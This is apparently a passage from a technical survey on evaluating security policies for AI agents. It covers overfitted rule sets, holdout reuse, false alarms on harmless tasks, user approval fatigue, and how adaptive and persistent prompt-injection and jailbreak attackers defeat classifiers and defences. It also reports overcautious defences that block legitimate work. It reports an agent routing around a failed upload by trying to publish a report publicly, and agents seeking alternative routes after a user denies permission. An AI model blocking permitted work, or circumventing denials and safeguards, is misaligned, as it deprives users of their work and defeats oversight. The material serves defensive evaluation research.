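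Edits that raise F1 on the labelled traces can lower it on others. On held-out traces of agents running code, the experts' unedited rules scored 0.698. A variant of AutoSpec that ranked predicates by simple coverage statistics instead of using the logic solver scored 0.480. It raised no false alarms but missed 26 of 38 unsafe traces, whereas the unedited rules missed one.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the tuning traces. That is plausible, but their figures don't establish it. Overfitted rules should do better on the tuning traces than on the held-out traces, but Ma and colleagues report the same precision (1.0) and recall (0.316) for the variant on both. One of the two pairs of figures may be a copying error.

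The full method did better. In a separate experiment, the researchers tuned the rules on 70% of the traces and tested them on the other 30%. For code, F1 was 0.973 on the tuning traces and 0.957 on the held-out traces. For simulated household robots, it was 0.889 and 0.842. The unedited robot rules scored 0.493 in the main comparison. Assuming they would have scored the same on both parts of this split, tuning raised F1 by about 0.40 on the tuning traces and 0.35 on the held-out traces, so the first figure was about 0.05 too high. This estimate is rough, because the held-out part contained only 30 robot traces and one more missed unsafe trace would have lowered F1 by at least 0.03, but most of the gain seems to be real.

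The headline scores are higher, at 0.980 for code and 0.933 for robots. Ma and colleagues describe both as held-out results, but the error counts imply that the robot score is not. The edited rules missed three unsafe traces and had a recall of 0.942, so the test must have included 52 unsafe traces (3 / 0.058). The counts for the unedited rules and the three other methods also give 52. That is every unsafe trace in the 100-trace robot dataset, so the test could be held out only if the program had tuned its rules without any unsafe examples.

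A plot of F1 on the tuning traces after each round of edits supports the same conclusion. For robots, F1 rises from 0.493 to 0.933, exactly the scores the main comparison gives for the unedited and edited rules. Together with the counts, this match implies that 0.933 is a score on traces the program had already used for tuning. The 0.842 from the 70/30 split is therefore the better estimate of how well the rules would do on new robot tasks.

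In the code comparison, the counts for the unedited rules and the other methods imply 38 unsafe traces, but AutoSpec's row (two false alarms, no misses and a precision of 0.960) implies 48, so the 0.698 and the 0.980 don't seem to come from the same set of traces. The safe code traces may also have been too easy. A language model wrote them, with prompts to avoid triggering the security predicates, and the rules consist of predicates. This would also affect the 0.957, however carefully the researchers split the data.

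### How repeated looks use up a test set

A test set can also gradually stop being held out. Each time designers look at a test score and change the policy in response, they learn a little about the test tasks, even if they never read them. After enough rounds, the test set has become another development set.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which reusing a holdout set inflated a classifier's score. The researchers generated 20,000 examples, each consisting of 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new examples. They put half the examples in a training set and half in a holdout set. Then they looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, kept the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training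 set, and built a classifier from those. It scored over 63% on the holdout set because they had used that set both to choose the numbers and to score the classifier.

Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which controls access to the holdout set. When a designer submits a version, the program computes its average score on the training set and on the holdout set. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus random noise, the program returns only the training score, so the designer learns only that the holdout score is roughly the same. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

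In the experiment, this prevented the false 63% but still let through a real signal when the researchers made 20 of the numbers informative. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of those checks reveal overfitting.

That guarantee is out of reach for agent tests. With the constants in the proof, twenty checks that are accurate to within ten points with 95% confidence would require more than a million holdout tasks, even with a budget of one. The researchers don't intend those constants for direct use and chose looser settings in their own experiment, but a benchmark with a hundred tasks is still far short of a million. Designers of agents can copy the idea of revealing less, for example by returning a rounded average or a pass or fail instead of the result of every task.

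In image recognition, reuse later proved less damaging than many people had feared. Researchers had tuned classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new pictures by closely following the original procedure. Every model they tried did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 points. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and each extra point on the old pictures went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. This suggests that tuning to the old pictures didn't cause the drop. If it had, the newest models should have gained least on the new pictures, because their designers had the most old results to learn from.

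Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were probably just slightly harder. They also found that small changes in how they selected correctly labelled pictures could move average accuracy by 14 points. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that anyone who wanted to do well on the new pictures should have kept improving on the old ones. The experiment can't rule out a loss from reusing the old pictures that is about the same for every model, since such a loss would not change the ranking.

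Safety policies may be easier to overfit to a test set than image classifiers are. With 10,000 pictures, sampling error is at most about one percentage point either way. With AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and a success rate of 70%, it is about nine points, so chance has much more influence on which policy scores best. Recht and colleagues also suggest that ordinary training produces a limited range of classifiers, few of which could exploit the quirks of one test set. Hand-written rules aren't limited in this way, because a rule can name a single payee or block a single phrase. A designer can therefore fix test tasks one by one without making the agent any safer elsewhere.

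There is some evidence of this kind of failure in agents. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used automatic optimisers to improve an agent on one set of command-line tasks and then introduced a second set. An optimiser called GEPA, which rewrites prompts in response to feedback, made strong gains on the original tasks, but its changes helped only weakly on the new ones or even did harm. Because the tasks changed as well, this experiment can't separate the effect of reusing a test from the effect of switching to a harder or different one. Repeating the ImageNet experiment on an agent benchmark could separate them, with new tasks written by the original procedure and many old policies run on them.

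### Scoring policies that keep learning

Some policies never reach a final version because they learn from each attack. An evaluator can test such a policy by running it on a task, recording the result, and only then letting it learn from what happened. Each task is therefore held out when the evaluator scores it. This method is called test-then-train scoring, or prequential evaluation in statistics. Le and colleagues use it to score Self-Evolving Defense, which writes new security policies after its failures, and they empty its memory before each benchmark.

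The average over such a run shows how well the policy adapts within one stream of tasks, but not whether the lessons would help with a different stream. The newer version of AgentDojo, for example, builds its 949 attacked cases by pairing only 35 attacker goals with many user tasks each. A policy that only memorised each goal after the attack succeeded, and blocked that goal from then on, would fail at most 35 times. Its attack success rate would be at most 3.7%, which looks excellent, but it would offer no protection at first against 35 new goals. The score would also improve if the benchmark paired each goal with more user tasks, because the same 35 failures would be a smaller share of the total.

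To measure transfer, an evaluator has to stop the policy from learning and then run it on tasks from another source. Le and colleagues froze the memory after 100 harmful requests, while an adaptive attacker continued with the rest of the benchmark. The frozen memory reduced the attacker's cumulative success by 43%, compared with 60% when the policy kept learning. Lessons from the first 100 requests therefore helped with later ones, but all the requests came from the same benchmark.

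## Normal test tasks: measuring what a policy costs legitimate users

A normal test set should contain the work people will give the agent once it is in use. An evaluator can use request logs, or interviews if the agent is new, to list what users ask for and how often, then draw tasks in roughly those proportions. But policies block some legitimate requests far more often than others, and those requests may be rare, so it helps to divide the set into three parts and score each separately.

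| Part of the normal test set | Example for an accounts department | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | Summarise this morning's email | The policy damages the agent in general, for example by blocking a tool it needs everywhere |
| Legitimate tasks that resemble attacks | Pay the invoice in a supplier's email, or follow the instructions in a file | The policy reacts to how text looks and ignores who authorised the action |
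| Legitimate tasks in unfamiliar domains | Check a clause in the office lease | The policy allows only the kinds of work its designer used to build it |

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests: 900 routine tasks, 80 that resemble attacks and 20 in unfamiliar domains. One policy makes the agent fail 40 tasks at random. A second blocks 40 of the 80 tasks that resemble attacks and no others. Both policies lose 4% of tasks, but users can mostly get around the first by asking again, while the second makes the agent nearly useless to someone whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as paying suppliers. A third policy that blocked every task in an unfamiliar domain would lose only 2%, the lowest of the three.

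Twenty tasks are too few for a reliable measurement. An evaluator can write 100 tasks of each of the three kinds, report a score for each kind, and weight the scores by 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to get the change in benign utility for the net-benefit formula.

A policy that does nothing causes no loss on normal tasks, so a small loss isn't a good sign by itself. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) tested AgentWarden, which limits an agent's tools and screens its calls. On AgentDojo, benign utility fell only from 90.7% to 89.7%, but attack success also fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%.

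### ActGov: the same rules on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

An experiment in *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of normal tasks can matter. ActGov is a permission check whose rules a language model writes in advance. The model bases the rules on tool specifications, which describe what each tool can do and how risky it is. It also uses records of normal tasks to find rules that are too strict and records of successful attacks to find missing rules.

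The model must write its rules using a fixed list of facts about each proposed call, not raw text. These facts include whether the call sends data out, whether the user's task permits the tool, and whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content. Code computes most of them. A language model supplies the few that require reading, and it must choose from a fixed set of answers.

The rules have three layers. The first limits the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request needs. The second contains general prohibitions, such as a ban on force-overwriting a code repository unless the task calls for it. The third sets conditions for doubtful cases, such as when the origin of an argument is unclear. After each revision, a program called Z3 searches for any combination of facts in which the rules would violate a stated security requirement. If it finds one, the model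 has to revise the rules. Passing this check proves that the rules meet the security requirements, but not that they let legitimate work through.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds and people reviewed them. The researchers built one set of rules on AgentDyn and another on AgentDojo, froze both, and tested each on both benchmarks. The agent in the transfer test was DeepSeek-v4-pro.

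| Tested on | Rules built on | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | No rules | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.086 |
| AgentDyn | AgentDyn | 0.600 | 0.511 | 0.007 |
| AgentDyn | AgentDojo | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.000 |
| AgentDojo | No rules | 0.878 | 0.839 | 0.061 |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 0.755 | 0.713 | 0.000 |
| AgentDojo | AgentDyn | 0.224 | 0.302 | 0.000 |

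An evaluator who ran only AgentDyn's attacks would rank the rules from AgentDojo first, although the agent could complete just 6 of 60 normal tasks under them. The attack scores correspond to 24, 2 and 0 successes in 280 cases. The difference between 2 and 0 could easily be chance, unlike the difference of 30 normal tasks.

The net-benefit formula ranks the policies differently. If 1% of tasks come with an attack and running costs are zero, the rules built on AgentDyn are better than no rules once the harm *H* of a successful attack exceeds about 213 *V*. The rules from AgentDojo are better than no rules once *H* exceeds about 778 *V*, and better than the rules built on AgentDyn once *H* exceeds about 7,000 *V*.

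Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the rules becoming very restrictive on unfamiliar tasks, which they say is consistent with a design that puts security first. The permission layer is probably the main cause, because it blocks any action it doesn't associate with the task. The prohibitions differ less, with eight rules appearing in both the AgentDyn set of 16 and the AgentDojo set of 11.

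ActGov's lead over two other defences, Progent and DRIFT, disappeared in the transfer test. With the same model on AgentDyn, the agent completed 0.600 of normal tasks under ActGov, 0.300 under DRIFT and 0.217 under Progent, but only ActGov used AgentDyn's training half to build its rules. With rules from AgentDojo, ActGov's figure was 0.100. An operator whose tasks resemble neither benchmark has little reason to expect the lead to hold.

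In another experiment, the researchers removed the human review, used half of the training data, and had three different models each write a set of rules. Attack success on AgentDyn was between 0.004 and 0.007 for all three sets (one or two successes in 280), while benign utility was 0.283, 0.317 and 0.533. Attack tests alone could not have shown that one policy let the agent complete nearly twice as many normal tasks as another.

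### Whether ActGov's normal tasks were held out

Zhang and colleagues split each benchmark's attack pairs into equal training and test halves, but they don't describe splitting the user tasks. All 60 of AgentDyn's user tasks seem to have been in the normal test, because every benign utility score is a multiple of 1/60. One score, 0.617, is 37 out of 60 and can't come from a test with 30 tasks. The AgentDojo scores fit a test with 49 of the 97 user tasks, so the researchers may have split the user tasks there.

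The same tasks were probably used to write the rules. The instructions to the rule-writing model include a list of "trusted clean tasks", each with the user's request, the tool calls that complete it and whether the run succeeded. If these came from AgentDyn, they were among the 60 tasks later used in the test. The attack pairs have the same problem. Each user task belongs to nine or ten pairs, so a random half of the pairs would include almost every task.

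The researchers' instructions forbid lists of approved task identifiers, exceptions for single cases, and any use of final test results. This stops the model from copying answers, but the model can still learn which tools and links these particular tasks need. For example, the finished system checks whether a web address is a trusted discount-coupon page or a trusted GitHub invitation, and AgentDyn's tasks include both. A company might reasonably want such rules for the sites its own agents visit.

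Even so, the 0.600 is best read as a score on familiar tasks. On new tasks in the same shopping, GitHub and household environments, it would probably be between 0.100 and 0.600, and the experiment can't narrow that range. Building the rules on 40 of the tasks and testing them on the other 20 would give a better estimate. The transfer scores don't have this problem, because the two benchmarks have different user tasks.

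### When following a stranger's instructions is the job

The rules from AgentDojo may have failed on AgentDyn partly because the two benchmarks' normal tasks differ. On AgentDojo, an agent can usually plan everything from the request. For example, to pay the bill in a named file, it reads the file and sends the money. Li and colleagues, who built AgentDyn, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. AgentDojo's emails and web pages also contain few helpful instructions. A policy can therefore do well on AgentDojo by making the agent ignore every instruction in tool output, or by blocking every step outside the original plan.

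Every user task in AgentDyn includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must read to finish. For example, a checkout page tells the agent to fetch a one-time code from the inbox, and an email contains a link for accepting a GitHub invitation. In one scenario, a friend's email looks much like an attack out of context, because it gives the user the friend's shopping username and password and asks the user to buy a light bulb through the friend's account.

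The benchmark also gives a policy fair clues about who wrote a piece of text. Attack text on a web page appears only in the advertising banner, where an outsider could plausibly have bought space, and genuine GitHub messages come from GitHub's real address. In AgentDojo, by contrast, an injection can appear in the main text of a person's own website, where a policy has no good way to tell whether the owner wrote it.

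Most defences reduced the agent's ability to complete users' tasks. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53.3% of normal tasks. Tool Filter, which chooses the permitted tools at the start, reduced this to 8.3% because it removed tools that became necessary later. Progent, which updates permissions during the task, reduced it to 6.7%, and DRIFT, which can revise an initial plan, reduced it to 30.0%. PromptGuard2 did not lower completion of normal tasks (60.0%), but utility under attack fell from 55.5% to 20.8% because, when this guard detects an injection, it discards the whole tool output, including information the user's task needs.

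Most of the defences that Li and colleagues compared on both benchmarks kept utility under attack above 50% on AgentDojo. Harder tasks alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o without a defence completed about half of the attacked tasks on both benchmarks. AgentDyn adds third-party instructions, but its tasks also take more steps (7.1 on average, compared with 3.5 on AgentDojo) and give the agent more tools (33 instead of 20). Li and colleagues attribute Progent's losses mainly to the larger number of tools. Labelling each task with the difficulties it contains would make these causes easier to separate.

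### How policies learn to block harmless text

In the study of surface heuristics described earlier, Li and colleagues kept the content of each test harmless and changed one superficial feature. Like the Llama model, a Mistral model trained with SecAlign tended to refuse the second of two harmless questions. It refused 1.1% of general-knowledge questions when they came first and 89.6% when they came second. The original Mistral refused under 3% in either position.

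To measure the effect of trigger words, the researchers used 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. ProtectAI's guard rejected 53.9% of them, compared with 13.8% of ordinary safe prompts, and LakeraGuard rejected 58.5%, compared with 9.1%. These comparisons exaggerate the effect of the words because the two sets of prompts differ in other ways too. When the researchers removed the words from the 113 prompts, ProtectAI's rejection rate fell to 23.8%, but LakeraGuard's fell only to 47.7%, so something else about those prompts must account for most of LakeraGuard's false alarms on them.

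The evidence on unfamiliar topics is weaker. With SecAlign training, average accuracy on three academic exams fell from 31.6% to 22.4% for the Llama model and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral. Li and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise beyond the topics in the defence's training data. However, five of the six averages match the results of the two-question experiment, so the drop seems to include all the refusals caused by position. On questions placed first, the Llama model lost 13 points on general knowledge and gained 2 on graduate-level science. Li and colleagues also made no comparison with familiar topics, and none of these tests involved tools.

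In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured false alarms more directly. They tested seven detectors that read an input and either block it or pass it to a language model. The best of the three they trained, which was based on DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on held-out data and blocked 1.2% of the harmless prompts there. But it blocked 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mentioned topics such as security, instructions or system prompts, and 48.1% of 600 harmless prompts that they wrote to resemble attacks.

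Those rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't estimate how often the detector would block ordinary traffic. But a low average block rate can hide a much higher rate on prompts like these. If 5% of an organisation's prompts were like the 872 and the rest were like the ordinary test data, the detector would block about 2.7% of harmless prompts overall, and more than half of those blocked would come from the 5%.

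Raising the alarm threshold didn't solve the problem, because many of the detector's false alarms had high scores. In one run, it gave about a third of all the difficult prompts an attack probability of at least 90%. No threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher brought the average false alarm rate on the public prompts below 22.6%.

Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts with attack-like language to the training data. False alarms fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. Increasing the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no clear difference either. Testing only on prompts written in the same style as the added examples would have made the problem look solved. This is the best evidence in these studies for holding out normal tasks from a different source, as well as attacks.

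Unfamiliar domains also caused errors. A simple word-frequency detector blocked 25.2% of harmless texts in law, 1.2% in finance, 0.4% in code and none in medicine. Averaging the four rates would hide how often the detector blocks legal texts, which is the rate a law firm needs.

### Approvals, retries and delays

Most of these tests treat a blocked action as lost work. This sometimes exaggerates the loss, because real users can approve a payment or rephrase a request, and the agent may find another way to finish. On AgentDyn, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, which a real user could have given, but asking ended the run. Li and colleagues therefore instructed the agents to finish every task without asking.

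Whether a task can still proceed with approval depends on the policy. Three of ActGov's 16 rules for AgentDyn call for approval or review instead of flat denial, but all 11 of its rules for AgentDojo are flat denials. Shire and Kim note that an input blocked by a detector in front of the model gets no second chance, because the model never receives it.

When users can approve an agent's actions, an evaluator can count the approvals. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) define TCR@*k* as the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human approvals per task. TCR@0 is the share it completes without any approvals, and with no limit on *k*, TCR@*k* is the ordinary task completion rate. They point out that earlier studies compared a defended agent at *k* = 0 with an undefended agent at unlimited *k*. That comparison counts a task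 as failed if the defended agent needs any approval to complete it, but treats all of the undefended agent's actions as approved.

Approvals still take the user's time. Suppose an email lists ten to-do items, each requiring a sensitive action. Under one design the user approves each action, and under another the user endorses the whole email once. If the task's value *V* equals ten minutes of the user's time and each decision takes 30 seconds, one endorsement uses up 0.05 *V* and ten approvals use up 0.5 *V*. The endorsement is riskier, though, because a user who overlooks an injection in the email has approved whatever follows from it.

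Kolluri and colleagues built an agent that plans to avoid unnecessary approvals and can ask for endorsements. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier agent with the same kind of protection. Their total counts approvals only on completed tasks. Readers also need the completion rate, because a policy could lower the total by making the agent fail difficult tasks.

Time is a better unit than the number of approvals because some approvals take longer than others. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes measuring human-seconds per authorised action and, separately, the time from the start of a task to the first authorised action. The second measure captures delay, since a request that takes 30 seconds to approve can hold up a task all night if it arrives after the user has gone home. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent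 Overreach?* (2026) compares permission schemes by the required actions they allow, the overreach they block, the prompts they show and the total time users spend on them. Of these, the first two belong on the benefit side of the formula and the time belongs in *c*.

A harder problem is that people also approve attacks. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) reports attack success, completed legitimate tasks, confirmations and false blocks side by side, but its simulated user follows a fixed rule, and real users are less careful. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files.

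The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a classifier. Researchers gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support a product change, and people might be more careful with their own files than in a test environment. But users also approved 97% of prompts in actual use.

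An evaluator therefore can't assume that users approve every legitimate action and reject every attack. Suppose attacks on an undefended agent succeed 30% of the time, and a policy asks the user to approve or reject each of those harmful actions. If the user rejects them all, attack success falls to zero. If the user rejects 13.6% of them, it falls only to 25.9%. If many needless prompts have lowered the user's rejection rate to 5%, it falls only to 28.5%. False alarms on normal tasks can thus weaken a policy against attacks, and scoring normal tasks and attacks separately won't reveal this effect.

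To measure this, the evaluator needs the same reviewers for normal and attacked tasks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends inserting harmless but incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking the proposed actions before they take effect.

An evaluator should also let the agent continue after a block, add the extra time and tokens to *c*, and check the final state for both the user's goal and any harm the agent did on the way. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents look for alternative routes after a user denies permission, which can feel like overreach if the user objected to the action's purpose and not just to one step. Another route can also be worse than the first. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude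 tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier stopped it.

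## Adversarial test tasks: unseen attacks and attackers who adapt

Attackers, unlike ordinary users, change their requests to get around a policy. An evaluator can hold out every task in an attack test and still learn little if the policy's designer has already studied the attacks. Separating four levels of test helps because a pass at each level supports a different claim.

| Test | What the evaluator does | What a pass supports |
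|---|---|---|
| Known attacks on new tasks | Puts attacks the designer has studied into tasks the designer has not seen | The policy stops these attacks outside the tasks used to build it |
| Unseen attack families | Holds out whole kinds of attack, not just some examples of each kind | The policy doesn't depend on the features of the attacks it was built on |
| Automated attacker | Lets a program revise its attacks in response to the policy, up to a fixed number of attempts | This program rarely succeeds within this many attempts |
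| Human testers | Has skilled people attack the guarded agent | These people rarely succeed with the time and information they had |

Passing an adversarial test doesn't show that the policy stops every attack, and each test also needs to be run alongside normal tasks. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations use a fixed attack strategy and don't report false alarms.

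### Average success and the best attack

A held-out sample of attacks estimates the average success rate of attacks in a fixed collection, but a real attacker looks for the attack that works best and then reuses it. Suppose a policy always stops 99 of the 100 attacks in a collection and never stops the other one. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works succeeds every time. A random sample of 20 attacks has an 80% chance of missing that attack, in which case the evaluator reports a success rate of zero.

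In the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and just over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from this data, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested.

Persistence also helps the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. With *a* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is

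1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Suppose a policy reduces success per attempt from 5% to 1%, a cut of 80%. Over 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls only from 99.4% to 63.4%. The per-attempt rate is the right figure for the net-benefit formula if each success steals another small sum, but the rate over all the attempts matters more if one success does all the damage, as when an agent leaks a password.

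Repeated attempts are not independent, so evaluators should measure how the attacker's success rate rises with more attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, with a 4.7% chance of success each, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The measured rates are most likely lower because some cases are much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts at those add little.

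The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Attacks with five different goals succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every goal had a 57% chance on each attempt, all five would almost certainly have been achieved within 25 attempts. CAISI also reports each goal separately, because sending a harmless email to a stranger does far less damage than running a malicious program.

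Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to attack 13 models, most of them from 2025. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer met conditions such as not revealing it. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% per attempt, but participants still found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and participants found a working attack in all 37. These figures compare models and don't measure the effect of adding a safety policy. To measure that, an evaluator would need comparable people to attack the same agent with and without the policy.

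### Self-Evolving Defense

Le and colleagues tested Self-Evolving Defense, which turns its own failures into rules, against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Before the agent starts a task, the system searches a library for rules that resemble the request. It adds at most three of them to the agent's instructions, along with the more general rules they fall under. After the task, a judge reads the full record of what the agent did. The judge is a separate call to the agent's language model and has no access to the benchmark's answers or attack labels.

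The library changes only when the judge finds harm. The judge then describes what went wrong, and the system writes up to three new rules from that description. Each rule states when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond. The system then merges duplicates and groups related rules under a broader one, which may catch a variant that none of the specific rules covers. One rule is to refuse role-play that would require the agent to abandon its safety guidelines. The system retrieved it 303 times and counted 289 of those uses as successful.

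The main comparison tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Some tests used the plain requests or adversarial prompts written in advance. In the others, an attacking program, either X-Teaming or AutoDAN-Turbo, revised its prompts in response to the guarded agent's replies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Policy | Direct requests | Adversarial prompts written in advance | X-Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
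|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 8.2% | 39.9% | 97.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 15.0% | 9.6% | 35.2% | 93.4% |
| DRIFT | 24.1% | 16.6% | 50.7% | 79.7% |
| GuardAgent | 23.4% | 18.2% | 47.4% | 87.8% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% |

On direct requests, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 nearly matches Self-Evolving Defense, allowing 9 successful attacks in 320 compared with 3. Under the adaptive attacks, its results are much closer to those of an agent with no policy. The attack success rate against Llama Guard 3 rose from 2.8% on direct requests to 39.9% under X-Teaming, but part of that increase reflects a stronger attack, since X-Teaming also succeeded more often against the undefended agent. The share of otherwise successful attacks that each policy prevented accounts for this difference and gives a fairer comparison. For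 Llama Guard 3, that share fell from 89% on direct requests to 20% under X-Teaming and almost zero under AutoDAN-Turbo. For Self-Evolving Defense, it fell from 96% on direct requests to 84% under X-Teaming and 82% under AutoDAN-Turbo.

The advantage was smaller on models that resisted these attacks better without a policy. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, X-Teaming succeeded 15.6% of the time without a policy, 10.1% with SafeHarbor and 8.5% with Self-Evolving Defense. The result also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo got past Self-Evolving Defense on ten, after a median of 11.5 rounds. An evaluator who stopped each attack after 11 rounds would have counted five of those ten successes.

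The learned rules seem to account for most of the gain. GuardAgent also used the agent's own model to check actions, but against a fixed specification, and it gave little protection against either adaptive attack. Storing successful attacks without turning them into rules reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98.0% to 42.3%. Writing rules from them reduced it to 28.1%, and organising the rules into groups reduced it to 17.8%.

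The rules somewhat reduced performance on harmless tasks. Le and colleagues froze a library of rules learned from AgentHarm's harmful tasks and applied it to the benchmark's harmless tasks. The average score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and refusals rose from zero to 5.1%. When the system kept learning on the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%, because the judge sometimes misclassified a legitimate step as harmful and the new rules then blocked similar tasks.

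HarmBench tests users who ask for harm, so the adaptive results don't show how well the policy protects an agent from hijacking. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 49.0% to 0.4%, or 4 of 949 cases, and benign utility stayed at 89.7%. But the AgentDojo attacks didn't adapt to the policy. The examples that Le and colleagues print from AgentDojo and AgentDyn use the same stock wording, so a rule written after the first few failures could match later cases. The AgentDojo result is therefore good evidence about known attacks on new tasks, but little evidence about a hijacker who changes the wording.

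The policy started each benchmark with an empty memory, so it could not use rules learned from the same tasks in an earlier run. But low attack rates under test-then-train scoring don't show that the policy protects a new user from the start, and the earliest AutoDAN-Turbo attacks succeeded while the library was still empty.

This design also cannot show whether rules learned from one attacker help against another. An evaluator could test that by building a library of rules under AutoDAN-Turbo attacks, freezing it, and then running X-Teaming against it. The attackers in Le and colleagues' adaptive tests only tried to get harmful answers, so a separate test should cover attackers who try to corrupt the library, for example by provoking rules so broad that they block legitimate work.

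### Eight defences on many datasets

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive prompt injections. They tested eight defences on 13 datasets of questions, summaries and code, using a small Qwen model without tools. Two of the three attacks were fixed. In the third, a program rewrote the injected text depending on whether the defence had caught it or the model had ignored it. The table shows averages across the datasets for four of the defences.

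| Defence | Utility without attack | Success of the two fixed attacks | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% and 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% and 11% | 86% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% and 27% | 79% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% and 4% | 21% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% and 0% | 1% |

PISanitizer stopped most fixed attacks without reducing utility, but it failed in most cases under the adaptive attack. A test that included only fixed attacks would therefore make it look like the best choice. The two defences in the table that resisted the adaptive attack better also reduced utility more, and Attention Tracker eliminated most of it.

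However, the gap between the fixed and adaptive columns exaggerates the effect of adaptation. The adaptive program made many attempts at each case and stopped at its first success, while the fixed attacks appear to have had one attempt each. Giving a non-adaptive attacker the same number of attempts, with varied wordings, would separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of extra attempts.

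Results also varied between agent benchmarks, even with fixed attacks. PISanitizer cut attack success from 42% to 7% on AgentDojo, but on WASP, which uses web pages, attack success was 38% with it and 37% without it. DataFilter raised utility from 52% to 68% on AgentDojo but lowered it from 62% to 6% on WASP. A developer who had tested either defence only on AgentDojo would have greatly overestimated how well it would perform on WASP.

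### Nine configurations under a long attack

A short adaptive test can also mislead. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, and the attacker made ten attempts per round.

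After 25 rounds, only the undefended chatbot had revealed everything. In longer runs, each of the five individual defences that screened inputs or instructed the model leaked severely, after between 39 and 277 rounds. The strongest of the five had leaked only a fragment in the first 25 rounds. Severe leaks came suddenly after long stretches of almost no progress, so a low early score gave little warning of them.

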